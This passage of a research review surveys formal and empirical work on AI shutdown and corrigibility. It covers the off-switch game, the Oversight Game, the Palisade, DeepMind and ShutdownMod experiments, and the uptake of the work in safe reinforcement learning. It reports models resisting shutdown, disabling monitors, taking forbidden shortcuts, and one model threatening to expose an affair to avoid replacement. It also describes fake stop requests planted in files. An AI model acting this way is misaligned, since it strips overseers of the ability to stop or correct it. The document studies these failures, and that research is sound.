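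Hudson tested the method in two small grid worlds against four alternatives: ordinary training, a small reward for updates, a large reward for updates, and a rule that forced the agent to accept updates. In one grid, shutdown signals could come from an approved or an unapproved channel, and each kind of signal had its own button to disable it. The agent was supposed to disable only the unapproved signal, which it usually did with the new method and almost never did with the alternatives.

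In the other grid, the agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit. If it picked unripe fruit under supervision, it received an update that made it pick only ripe fruit from then on. Hudson wanted the agent to pick fruit as if there were no supervision, and accept the update if it came. The new method came closest to this. A large reward for updates did about as well overall, but the agent often ignored ripe fruit next to it to seek out supervised fruit and get an update.

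Hudson also described the transformed goal in a prompt to three language models working on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. With this goal, the models disabled a monitor in 1% of cases on average, compared with 73% when their goal was simply to pass the tests. Hudson didn't train the models on the transformed goal, so the experiment tests how they follow a description of it.

Hudson also criticises Thornley's proposal, because an agent that compares only trajectories of the same length gives full consideration to long ones even when they are very unlikely. If it had a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command, it might choose its actions entirely for that case. Hudson's agent accepts the command, but only because the designers have already told it which channels to obey.

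### The Oversight Game

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati work at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business, outside the groups that started this research. Overman and Bayati (2025) describe their model in *The Oversight Game*, released that October, as a generalisation of the off-switch game. In each round, an already trained AI system proposes an action. A control layer then chooses to go ahead ("play") or to "ask". At the same time, the human chooses to "trust" the system or "oversee" it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system asks and the human oversees.

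They assume that the two players are in a Markov potential game, in which a single function tracks how much any player gains or loses by changing its own policy. They also assume that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these assumptions, if the system gains by going ahead instead of asking, the human can't lose, because the system's gain must raise the shared function and the human's value rises with it.

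The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the players the same reward, but Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this makes the theorem trivial. Their shared reward includes a penalty for unsafe actions and smaller penalties for asking and overseeing. The designers must therefore know which actions are unsafe, though they don't need to know the system's original goal.

In one experiment, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in its way. Entering the lava carried a penalty of 50, while asking and overseeing carried penalties of 0.1 each. Intervening is therefore worthwhile whenever the immediate chance of hitting lava is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. The simulated human could only pick a safe move at random. After training, the agent and simulated human avoided the lava completely and intervened in about 28% of steps.

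They also built 144 tasks for language models, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one as the assistant and one as the human, on 114 of the tasks and kept the other 30 for testing. After training, the assistant asked 99.4% of the time in risky situations and 3.9% in safe ones. No real people took part, so the results show that two models can learn to coordinate but not that a busy person would do as well.

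Overman and Bayati engage closely with the off-switch game, but their paper isn't an extension of it by the strict definition, because their theorem is about a different model. They keep the choice between acting and asking, add many rounds, and let both players learn. In the original game, the robot defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants. Their system doesn't have that uncertainty and doesn't try to find out what the human wants.

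The paper is still good evidence that the subject reached reinforcement-learning researchers outside the safety organisations. Neither author lists a safety organisation as an affiliation. Overman had co-written a paper on learning in Markov potential games for the 2022 conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, so the paper's tools came from an existing line of research.

### Putting shutdown above every other goal

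Benavoli and colleagues, researchers in Dublin and Lugano, recast the off-switch game as a signalling game. They followed that work in December 2025 with the longer paper that summarises Thornley's theorem. One of them also has a post at Kozminski University in Warsaw.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who judge answers to produce training data for language models should be able to leave a comparison open. These people usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when they can't compare them, so they may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot learning from those choices will treat the inconsistency as error, and the Berkeley group had shown that a robot has less reason to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes.

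They also prove a version of Thornley's theorem in their own framework. They assume that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent of each other, so a robot can add the two values together. If carrying on with a task is worth 10, a robot that gives being off a fixed value of 5 will evade shutdown to finish the task, while one that gives it a fixed value of 20 will prefer to be off even when nobody has asked.

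The value of being off therefore has to depend on what the person says. But if the robot gets 20 for following the instruction, whether that is to shut down or to carry on, it would still evade shutdown for a task worth more than 20. Benavoli and colleagues solve this by giving the shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no task value can outweigh it. Such preferences are called "non-Archimedean" because one value is infinitely larger than another. Nayebi gets a similar ranking with finite weights by limiting how much any task can be worth.

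Because obedience has strict priority, the robot would abandon its task, however valuable, if that raised its chance of obeying from 99.99% to 99.991%. It might spend all its time guarding the switch. Holtman had a similar concern, fearing that a large penalty would make an agent guard its reward function against meteorites.

This paper is an extension in the strict sense because it proves new results about the off-switch game and reworks Thornley's theorem under different assumptions. It is less clearly an example of mainstream reinforcement learning, since its tools come from decision theory and from methods for learning people's preferences from their choices, and its authors' two papers on the subject don't train agents by trial and error.

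## Shutdown experiments on language models, 2025 and 2026

The formal papers are about what an ideal agent would do with a reward function the modeller has written down. By 2025, companies were selling language models that could run commands on a computer and work through long tasks. Nobody could write down the reward function of such a model, but researchers could give the model a job, tell it to stop, and count how often it stopped.

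In 2017, DeepMind tested the off switch by experiment rather than proof, but with small agents trained for a single warehouse. In 2023, Perez and colleagues asked language models about shutdown. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026), models with more training on human feedback stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. A model's answers to a questionnaire may not match what it does with access to a computer, so later experiments gave models tools.

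### The Palisade experiment

The best-known test came from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 as "Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs". They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems.

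Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to accept it. When the user's message told them to accept it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was told that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

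*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that models resisted shutdown more often when Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, even though the system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's. This may explain conflicting accounts of Grok 4. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that it resisted about 90% of the time even under Palisade's strengthened instruction.

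Palisade's researchers thought the models more likely resisted shutdown because of a drive to complete the assigned task than because they wanted to live, ScienceAlert reported. The parcel robot covers its switch for a similar reason.

### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised the main objection in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* in July 2025. The user had asked the models both to finish the maths problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. The researchers thought the models were resolving that conflict badly rather than pursuing an aim of their own.

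They rebuilt the test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the warning, which is a stricter measure than Palisade's. If the model tried to save its answers first, the run counted as a failure.

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance over 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
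| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. In 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. With the advance instruction, fewer runs were non-compliant, but 89% of them included this possibility.

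The fourth version is good evidence against a strong survival drive, because a model that valued its own existence should have resisted being wiped. The fifth is less informative, because an agent that cares only about finishing its task has no reason to stay on once the task is done. The formal theory and the ambiguity explanation therefore predict the same result. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

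In follow-up tests that Palisade published while the Google DeepMind team was preparing its post, clearer wording reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well than its own. The team took this as more evidence that the behaviour depends on small changes in wording, and thought the test too noisy to show whether models have a mild preference for staying on. However, it saw a real danger of accidents, because developers can't foresee every conflict between their instructions.

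Commenters on the post disagreed about how reassuring this was. One reader argued that the models had done exactly what theorists feared by working out that a goal is harder to reach if they are switched off. The reader added that developers can't write an exception for every harmful step that would help with a task. One of the post's authors replied that if a plain sentence can set a model's goal, another can limit it, and that the serious danger is a goal that persists from one task to the next whatever the user says.

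The objection works against the idea of a survival instinct, which Palisade hadn't proposed as the likely cause. It is less reassuring about control, because "Allow yourself to be shut down" is a fairly clear order and Grok 4 disobeyed it in most runs. But Thorstad points out that nearly all the resistance after such an order came from Grok 4, and that the task involved no harm to anyone. The results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

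A separate experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar weakness. Lynch and colleagues gave models fictional company emails that revealed a plan to shut them down and a supervisor's affair, and Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates this as weak positive evidence of self-preservation. The scenario made a harmful act the only way for the model to protect its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given.

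### Tests with an honest way out

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove both problems. They work in Bielefeld, Bochum and Tübingen, with funding from Coefficient Giving. Each of their seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In one, an agent has to submit analyses before the company retires the machine it is working on. The agent may ask for an extension but may not interfere with the shutdown.

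Together, the ten models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Some of the tasks concern budgets or computing quotas rather than shutdown, so the 5.1% isn't a shutdown-resistance rate.

Blocking the official procedure raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it 7.6 percentage points less often if it no longer helped with the task. That fits the power-seeking literature's basic claim that agents take such steps because they are useful, although the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the user.

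Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), at Sapienza University and the company ItalAI, used no shutdown command in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. They showed 23 models the test scores of two AI systems, an old one in use and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered once as the old system and once as the new one. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of 1,000 scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the old system when playing the old one and replacing it when playing the new one.

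Thirteen of the models scored above 40%. Scores ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. A model that chose by coin toss would score 25%, but it would show the opposite reversal equally often, and the tested models rarely did. Scores improved with longer reasoning, falling for Qwen3-8B from 85.6% with reasoning off to 41.6% with it on.

It is less clear that this measures self-preservation. A model may score highly because it argues for its assigned role, as a lawyer argues for whichever client has hired them. The reversals were most common when the two systems' scores were less than two points apart, where either decision is easy to defend.

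### ShutdownMod

In *ShutdownMod* (October 2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues introduced a way of turning almost any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. They cut the record off at some point, add a request to stop, and see what the model does next. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) had used a related design a few months earlier, sending an agent a halt during a routine server check and counting the commands it ran afterwards.

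Param Biyani was at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and two co-authors were at an organisation called SEAR. The others were at the University of Washington, the National University of Singapore and Imperial College London. They include Elliott Thornley, now in Singapore, and Christos Ziakas, who had worked with Thornley on training agents to be neutral about shutdown.

Biyani and colleagues' main improvement was a signature check. They told each model who its trusted operator was and gave it a way to verify that a request was genuine. Without such a check, an agent can't always tell whether a message saying "stop" comes from its operator or from someone trying to disrupt its work, so refusing may be reasonable. The researchers tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request and ten interruption points, for a total of 63,000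 tests.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). Failures included refusing, asking to postpone and continuing to work. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had checked the signature and the check had shown it was valid. Some models gave finishing or submitting their work first as the reason. In one case, Kimi K3 responded to a token-budget warning that instructed it to stop at once by hurrying to apply its fix.

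The researchers also sent requests without any signature system, and separately planted fake requests in files that the agent read while working. The right response to a planted request is to carry on working.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
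| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the most obedient models were mostly also the easiest to fool. Checking signatures removed this tradeoff most clearly for Fable 5, which ignored nearly a quarter of unsigned requests but no signed ones. Much of the resistance recorded in earlier tests could therefore have been doubt about who was asking.

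The low failure rates may make the models look better than they are if the models recognised the tests. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test, averaging about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. The average for SWE-chat was 0.79, close to the 0.81 for genuine transcripts. The three collections also used different software and scoring rules, so the differences between their failure rates may not come from the tasks.

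*ShutdownMod* covers only part of the shutdown problem. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would get a perfect score if it talked its operator out of ever sending a request. The Palisade experiment comes closer to covering this kind of behavior, because its models could interfere with the shutdown before it happened.

### What the experiments take from the formal papers

Biyani and colleagues cite almost the whole formal literature, including the 2015 corrigibility paper, Orseau and Armstrong, the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems. They use it to explain why agents might resist shutdown, but their test uses none of its formal models. Safe interruptibility, for instance, concerns agents that are still learning, whereas the language models in *ShutdownMod* have finished training and learn nothing lasting from the request.

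Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite the 2021 power-seeking paper, Krakovna and Kramár, and Thornley, but none of the main papers from 2015 to 2017. Their comparison of useful and useless shortcuts comes closest to testing a theoretical prediction, though they don't estimate a reward function or count the goals that would favour a shortcut. Migliarini and colleagues cite the 2021 theorems and Thornley as background, but their test has no counterpart in either.

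Davaripour's study borrows even less from the off-switch game, which it cites in its introduction. Davaripour asks a small language model to choose between "STOP" and "KEEP" in written scenarios, and adjusts the model's internal activity to push it towards "STOP". This worked in two of 192 new scenarios, and in each of those for only one order of the two answers. The game's central idea is that a person's choice can give the machine information, and the experiment includes no such person.

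The Google DeepMind post mentions none of the formal papers, but it is connected to them through Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2021 power-seeking paper and suggested the investigation.

None of these experiments strictly extends the formal work. The training experiments by Cullen and colleagues come closer to continuing it, because they test Thornley's own proposal.

### Another meaning of "interruptible"

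*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) uses the vocabulary of shutdown research but does not build on that research. It was included in ICML's 2026 programme. The paper studies models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In it, a model is interruptible if its answers stay accurate when the user demands an answer immediately, tells the model to hurry, or changes the problem while the model is working on it.

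Language models often failed to adapt when they were interrupted while reasoning. Changing the problem late in the reasoning cut accuracy by up to 60%, partly because models treated the correction as possibly wrong and returned to the original question. Some models that were told to hurry stopped reasoning almost at once, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. Others that had to answer immediately continued reasoning inside the answer, making it up to ten times as long as usual.

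That last behaviour looks like resistance to a stop command. Wu and colleagues treat it as a hidden use of computing resources and a failure to follow the user's instruction, but don't ask whether the model has an incentive to keep going. Their work builds on a 1988 AAAI paper by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy about planning under time limits with "anytime" methods, which can give a usable answer whenever someone stops them. They don't cite Orseau and Armstrong or the corrigibility, off-switch and power-seeking papers, although their funders include an industrial programme of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, which includes CHAI.

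## How far reinforcement-learning research cited or used this work

Safe reinforcement learning, a subfield concerned with agents that could do harm, trains agents to keep within limits on cost or danger while they earn reward. Researchers apply it to cars, robot arms and drug dosing. If the shutdown papers found readers outside the safety organisations, some of those readers should be in this subfield. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, report that its literature grew from tens of publications to over a thousand within a few years of a 2015 survey.

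### How safe reinforcement learning defines safety

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state the goal as earning the most reward while satisfying safety constraints, both in training and in use. The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Each step now brings the agent a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit, d, on the cost. The agent's problem is then:

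maximise J(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total discounted reward under the policy π, and C(π) is the expected total discounted cost. A cost might stand for a collision, too much force in a robot's joint, or a dose above the safe maximum.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven of the many ways researchers write the constraint. The seven are shown here with examples for a warehouse robot.

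| What the designer limits | Example |
|---|---|
| Average total cost | On average, two collisions per shift |
| Average time in unsafe states | On average, one minute per shift on the loading ramp |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | A 1% chance per shift of going onto the ramp |
| Average cost at each step, with a limit that can change | Average force on a box, with a lower limit for fragile goods |
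| Total cost in every run | Never more than two collisions in a shift |
| Cost at every step, with a fixed limit | Never faster than 2 metres per second |
| Cost at every step, with a limit that can change | Never faster than the limit for the aisle |

A limit on an average can allow many violations in a short period. An average of two collisions per shift allows ten in one shift if the next four have none. Wachi and colleagues also show that a limit on a total is equivalent to a limit on each step, provided the agent keeps a running budget. For example, a robot allowed two collisions in a shift has one left after the first.

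All seven versions take the cost function or the set of unsafe states as given. They require an agent to stay off the ramp, but they don't address whether the agent should let a person change the rule or switch the agent off. They account for a shutdown incentive only if the designer has already thought of it and given it a cost.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a wider set of definitions. Under one, agents are safe if "they act, reason, and generalize obeying human desires", which could easily include obeying an order to stop. But the survey's mathematics uses the same constrained model, with costs and limits. Brunke and colleagues do much the same for robotics. Their three levels of safety correspond to encouraging an agent to satisfy its constraints, making it do so with a given probability, and guaranteeing that it does.

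### The parcel robot with a cost limit

A cost limit can unintentionally affect a shutdown incentive. The parcel robot earns about 5.3 points if it leaves its switch exposed and 9 if it covers the switch first. Suppose it also has a 2% chance of bumping into somebody in each minute of deliveries, with a cost of 1 per bump. The expected discounted cost is about 0.11 (0.02 × 5.3) with the switch exposed and 0.18 (0.02 × 9) with it covered.

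If the limit is 0.2, both plans are allowed and the robot covers the switch. If the limit is 0.15, it can't always do so, but it can cover the switch with a probability of about 0.6, which earns about 7.5 points on average and uses up the whole limit. Altman showed that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. If the limit is 0.1, the robot has to skip some deliveries. It then earns 5 points whether or not it covers the switch, but only because it has no use for the extra time.

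Many algorithms handle the limit by giving cost a weight, λ. The agent maximises reward minus λ times cost, and the algorithm raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. For the parcel robot, a minute of deliveries adds 1 − 0.02λ to the total being maximised.

At λ = 30, each minute of deliveries earns 0.4 points, so covering the switch is worth 3.6 points and leaving it exposed is worth only 2.1. At λ = 60, each minute loses 0.2 points, so covering the switch is worth −1.8 and leaving it exposed about −1.1. The robot then does better if the supervisor switches it off soon, and would do better still if it could press the switch itself. As λ moves up and down during training, the same robot could go from avoiding shutdown to seeking it.

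In safe reinforcement learning, a designer can forbid tampering by giving the act of covering the switch a cost of 1 and setting the cost limit at 0. But an agent that still gains by staying on will look for methods the designer didn't list, a problem Soares and colleagues raised about penalties in 2015.

### When a safe agent should avoid being stopped

Some standard techniques in safe reinforcement learning rely on the incentive that the shutdown papers try to remove. Kushwaha and colleagues describe one way to enforce a strict limit, in which any violation sends the agent to a failure state that it can never leave, with a heavy penalty. The agent learns to respect the limit to avoid that state. Brunke and colleagues ran a test in which a cart had to balance a pole without leaving a set stretch of track, and the task ended at the first violation.

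This is sensible when the agent can avoid the failure state only by behaving well. It goes wrong if the agent can also interfere with the mechanism that ends the task. An agent that has learned to avoid being stopped might then disable it and keep breaking the limit.

In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a definition of safety that seems to count permanent shutdown as dangerous. Under their definition, a safe agent can always return to states it has visited, so all its mistakes are reversible. They wanted to keep robots from falling down stairs or getting stuck. But if the model includes an "off" state that the robot can't leave, a robot that strictly follows this rule has to avoid that state. Abbeel later co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", in which the robot should usually let a person switch it off.

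Both literatures also deal with agents whose actions are overridden during learning. Many safe-learning systems put a filter between the agent and the machine it controls, which replaces a dangerous action with a nearby safe one. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions also replace the agent's chosen action, and Langlois and Everitt showed that what an agent learns from interruptions depends on whether it records the action it chose or the one carried out.

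Suppose a Q-learning robot tries to drive down an aisle at 3 metres per second and a filter slows it to 1. If the robot records the speed it chose, it will attribute the slow progress to the aisle and may learn to take a route where the filter doesn't act. If it records its actual speed, it has no such reason to avoid the aisle. The theory of interruptions is useful here regardless of one's views about superintelligence.

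### Three reference lists

Surveys quickly show which papers researchers consider part of their subfield. This small sample includes three surveys, by Gu and colleagues, Wachi and colleagues, and Kushwaha and colleagues, ranging from 2022 to a version dated April 2026. All three appeared after the four main papers on shutdown: "Corrigibility" (2015), "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), "The Off-Switch Game" (2017) and "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" (2021).

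| Survey | How many of the four it cites | Closest works it cites, and what for |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | None | A 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for agents that learn what a person wants; *AI Safety Gridworlds*, as a benchmark |
| Wachi and colleagues | None | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for the importance of safety in real-world uses |
| Kushwaha and colleagues | None | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, for the need to avoid catastrophic failures; *AI Safety Gridworlds*, for tests of side effects and badly specified rewards |

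Gu and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four others. Brunke and colleagues' robotics survey, which is not part of the count, also cites *AI Safety Gridworlds* as a source of benchmarks.

Gu and colleagues came closest to citing the shutdown papers. The 2016 paper they cite has the same four authors as "The Off-Switch Game", which grew out of it. They also cite a 2020 paper co-written by Hadfield-Menell and Russell, in a passage about people who deliberately mislead a learning system, as pranksters did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and work on AI safety through debate and on learning rewards from people. They had therefore read some of the AI safety literature, but they did not cite "The Off-Switch Game".

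Kushwaha and colleagues separate alignment and reward specification from safe reinforcement learning, calling the problems "complementary". In their view, one method can give an agent the right goal while another keeps it within its limits. Shutdown doesn't fit neatly into that division, because an off switch is useful mainly when the goal or the limits turn out to be wrong.

Three surveys are too few to show that the subfield ignored the work. Even if half of all such surveys cited at least one of the four papers, there would be about a one in eight chance that none of three randomly chosen surveys did. These three also focus on constraints, and a survey leaves out far more papers than it includes. Still, the absence of the shutdown papers from all three makes it unlikely that they are standard references in the subfield.

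### Why citation totals wouldn't settle the question

No citation index was accessible, so this section has no dated citation totals for the four papers. Totals would be of limited help anyway, because they don't distinguish citations by close colleagues from citations by strangers in other fields.

The growth of AI safety research makes citation totals a worse measure of influence outside the field. ICML and ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, together accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026. If one in twenty of those cited "The Off-Switch Game", it would gain 50 citations from them in a year, even with no new readers outside the safety field. Totals also don't show why a paper was cited. For example, Biyani and colleagues' paper on shutdown tests cited all four papers but used none of their models.

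The average citation count for AI safety articles is also no guide to how often anyone cites work on off switches. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, estimated that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. According to its *The state of global AI safety research*, AI safety articles had 33 citations on average, against 16 for AI articles in general. The prominent groups of papers ETO names deal with data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explaining models' decisions, and inputs unlike the training data.

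A useful count would record who wrote each citing paper, who funded it, and how it used the earlier result. Even then, many authors would be hard to classify by affiliation. In a co-authorship map of 200 well-known AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, over 60% of the best-connected quarter of authors had more than one affiliation across their papers. Most authors with several affiliations had changed jobs mid-career. A citation from someone who has since moved from a university to a safety team could be counted under either.

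### A classification of 55,794 conference papers

A 2026 project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model put 2,328 of them (4.2%) under AI safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS. More than half of that rise came after 2024.

The project then searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found them in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 (56%) and 150 of the 954 available from 2026 (16%). The number of papers without a link rose from 4 to 804. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, far too few to explain the change. By the motive test, then, AI safety in general has spread well beyond the organisations that first promoted it.

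It is much less clear that work on shutdown spread with it. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers are about interpreting models' internal workings, training models to behave as intended, making them robust to hostile inputs, or looking for ways to make them misbehave. Only 27, or about one in every 2,000 accepted papers, come under "agent foundations", the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason.

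The 27 papers are in the agent foundations category, which also includes decision theory and other work with no connection to off switches. Some papers on corrigibility may be in other categories. A paper on training agents to accept shutdown could easily be under "alignment training", which has 457 papers, and one on when a machine should ask permission might be under "scalable oversight", which has 164. The number of corrigibility papers could therefore be higher or lower than 27.

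The project also omits UAI, which published Orseau and Armstrong's paper; IJCAI, which published "The Off-Switch Game"; and AAAI, which published Langlois and Everitt's paper. Its coverage starts two years too late to include the Lausanne group's extension. The data are therefore better evidence of where safety research went after 2019 than of who took up the early shutdown papers.

### What AI researchers knew about the problem

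Researchers can only build on ideas they know about. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI researchers and engineers how well they knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the common name for Omohundro's idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to survive and gather resources.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Of the academics who responded, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name, compared with 63% of all respondents.

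At least 37% had heard of instrumental convergence: 21% said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it, and about 16% knew a little. Everyone in the bottom group who chose "heard of it" over "never heard of it" had also heard of the term. The paper's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21%, which leaves out the people who knew less.

Specialisation explains some of this unfamiliarity, since 44% of the academics knew equally little about Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. But instrumental convergence was clearly less familiar.

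People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, but 35% agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 on that second statement and safety researchers 1.29.

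In the survey, 15% of people familiar with scalable oversight (safety research on supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought they could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

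The percentages Field gives for respondents' careers fit a total of 86 answers, which would mean only about 57 academics and eight safety researchers. With 57 people, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even in a random sample. The sample wasn't random, because nine in ten people didn't reply and Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI safety. Field also didn't report separate results for reinforcement learning, so the survey shows what a small group of AI researchers knew and is only indirect evidence of what people in safe reinforcement learning knew.

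### Possible reasons for the low uptake

One possibility is that Orseau and Armstrong's result made the problem look solved. Q-learning was already a standard algorithm, and readers of their abstract might have concluded that little was left to do. Nobody appears to have tested this by asking researchers. The three surveys offer weak evidence against it, because none of them cites Orseau and Armstrong. Researchers usually cite the results that settle their subfield's questions, as all three surveys do with Altman's book. One NeurIPS reviewer of the Lausanne paper also thought the 2016 work had opened up research rather than closed it.

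The benchmarks offer a better explanation: in the usual tests, agents can't affect their own shutdown. In Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, a simulated robot is penalized for running into obstacles or entering dangerous areas. Other tests have the agent steer a car along a motorway or keep a drone steady. This explanation needs some qualification, though, because *AI Safety Gridworlds* has offered an off-switch test since 2017, and its code is public. Researchers in the subfield therefore had a suitable test available, and the survey by Gu and colleagues reproduces a picture of it and explains how the agent can turn off the interruptions.

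The off-switch test lacks a cost for misbehaving. Gu and colleagues say that the agent incurs costs in two other tests from the same suite, for touching water in one and for misbehaving in front of a supervisor in the other, but they mention no cost for turning off the interruptions. An algorithm designed to keep costs below a limit would have no costs to limit in such a test, so it would simply maximise reward by using the button. If the designers added a cost for using the button, they would be telling the agent how to pass the test.

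Researchers may also have found the threat too speculative. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 37% agreed that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own. People with those views would have little reason to study machines that resist shutdown. But 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought safety work often wasted time. Scepticism on that scale could explain why most researchers stayed away, but it explains less convincingly why even surveys about safety omit the problem.

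The conference data partly fit this explanation. The share of accepted papers about safety nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, when language models were already widely used and the risks were easier to see. But language models also gave researchers something easy to experiment on, so the increase may not have come mainly from a change of opinion about the threat.

Publication in obscure places explains little. Armstrong's 2010 report and the 2015 corrigibility paper appeared outside the main conferences, but the later papers appeared at UAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS. The surveys also cite unreviewed work, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which they list as preprints. Holtman thought difficult mathematics had put readers off his own work, but it is unlikely to have deterred a subfield whose surveys are full of theorems.

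The most likely reason is that the shutdown papers address a problem that safe reinforcement learning isn't set up to solve. In the shutdown papers, a person has an off switch because the designers may have got the costs wrong. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning start with a known cost and look for an algorithm that keeps it below a limit. They also tend to see human intervention as something to do without. One of the open problems that Kushwaha and colleagues list is to prevent every violation during training "without relying on a human in the loop". Wachi and colleagues recommend learning from data collected in advance, so there is no robot for anyone to interrupt while it learns.

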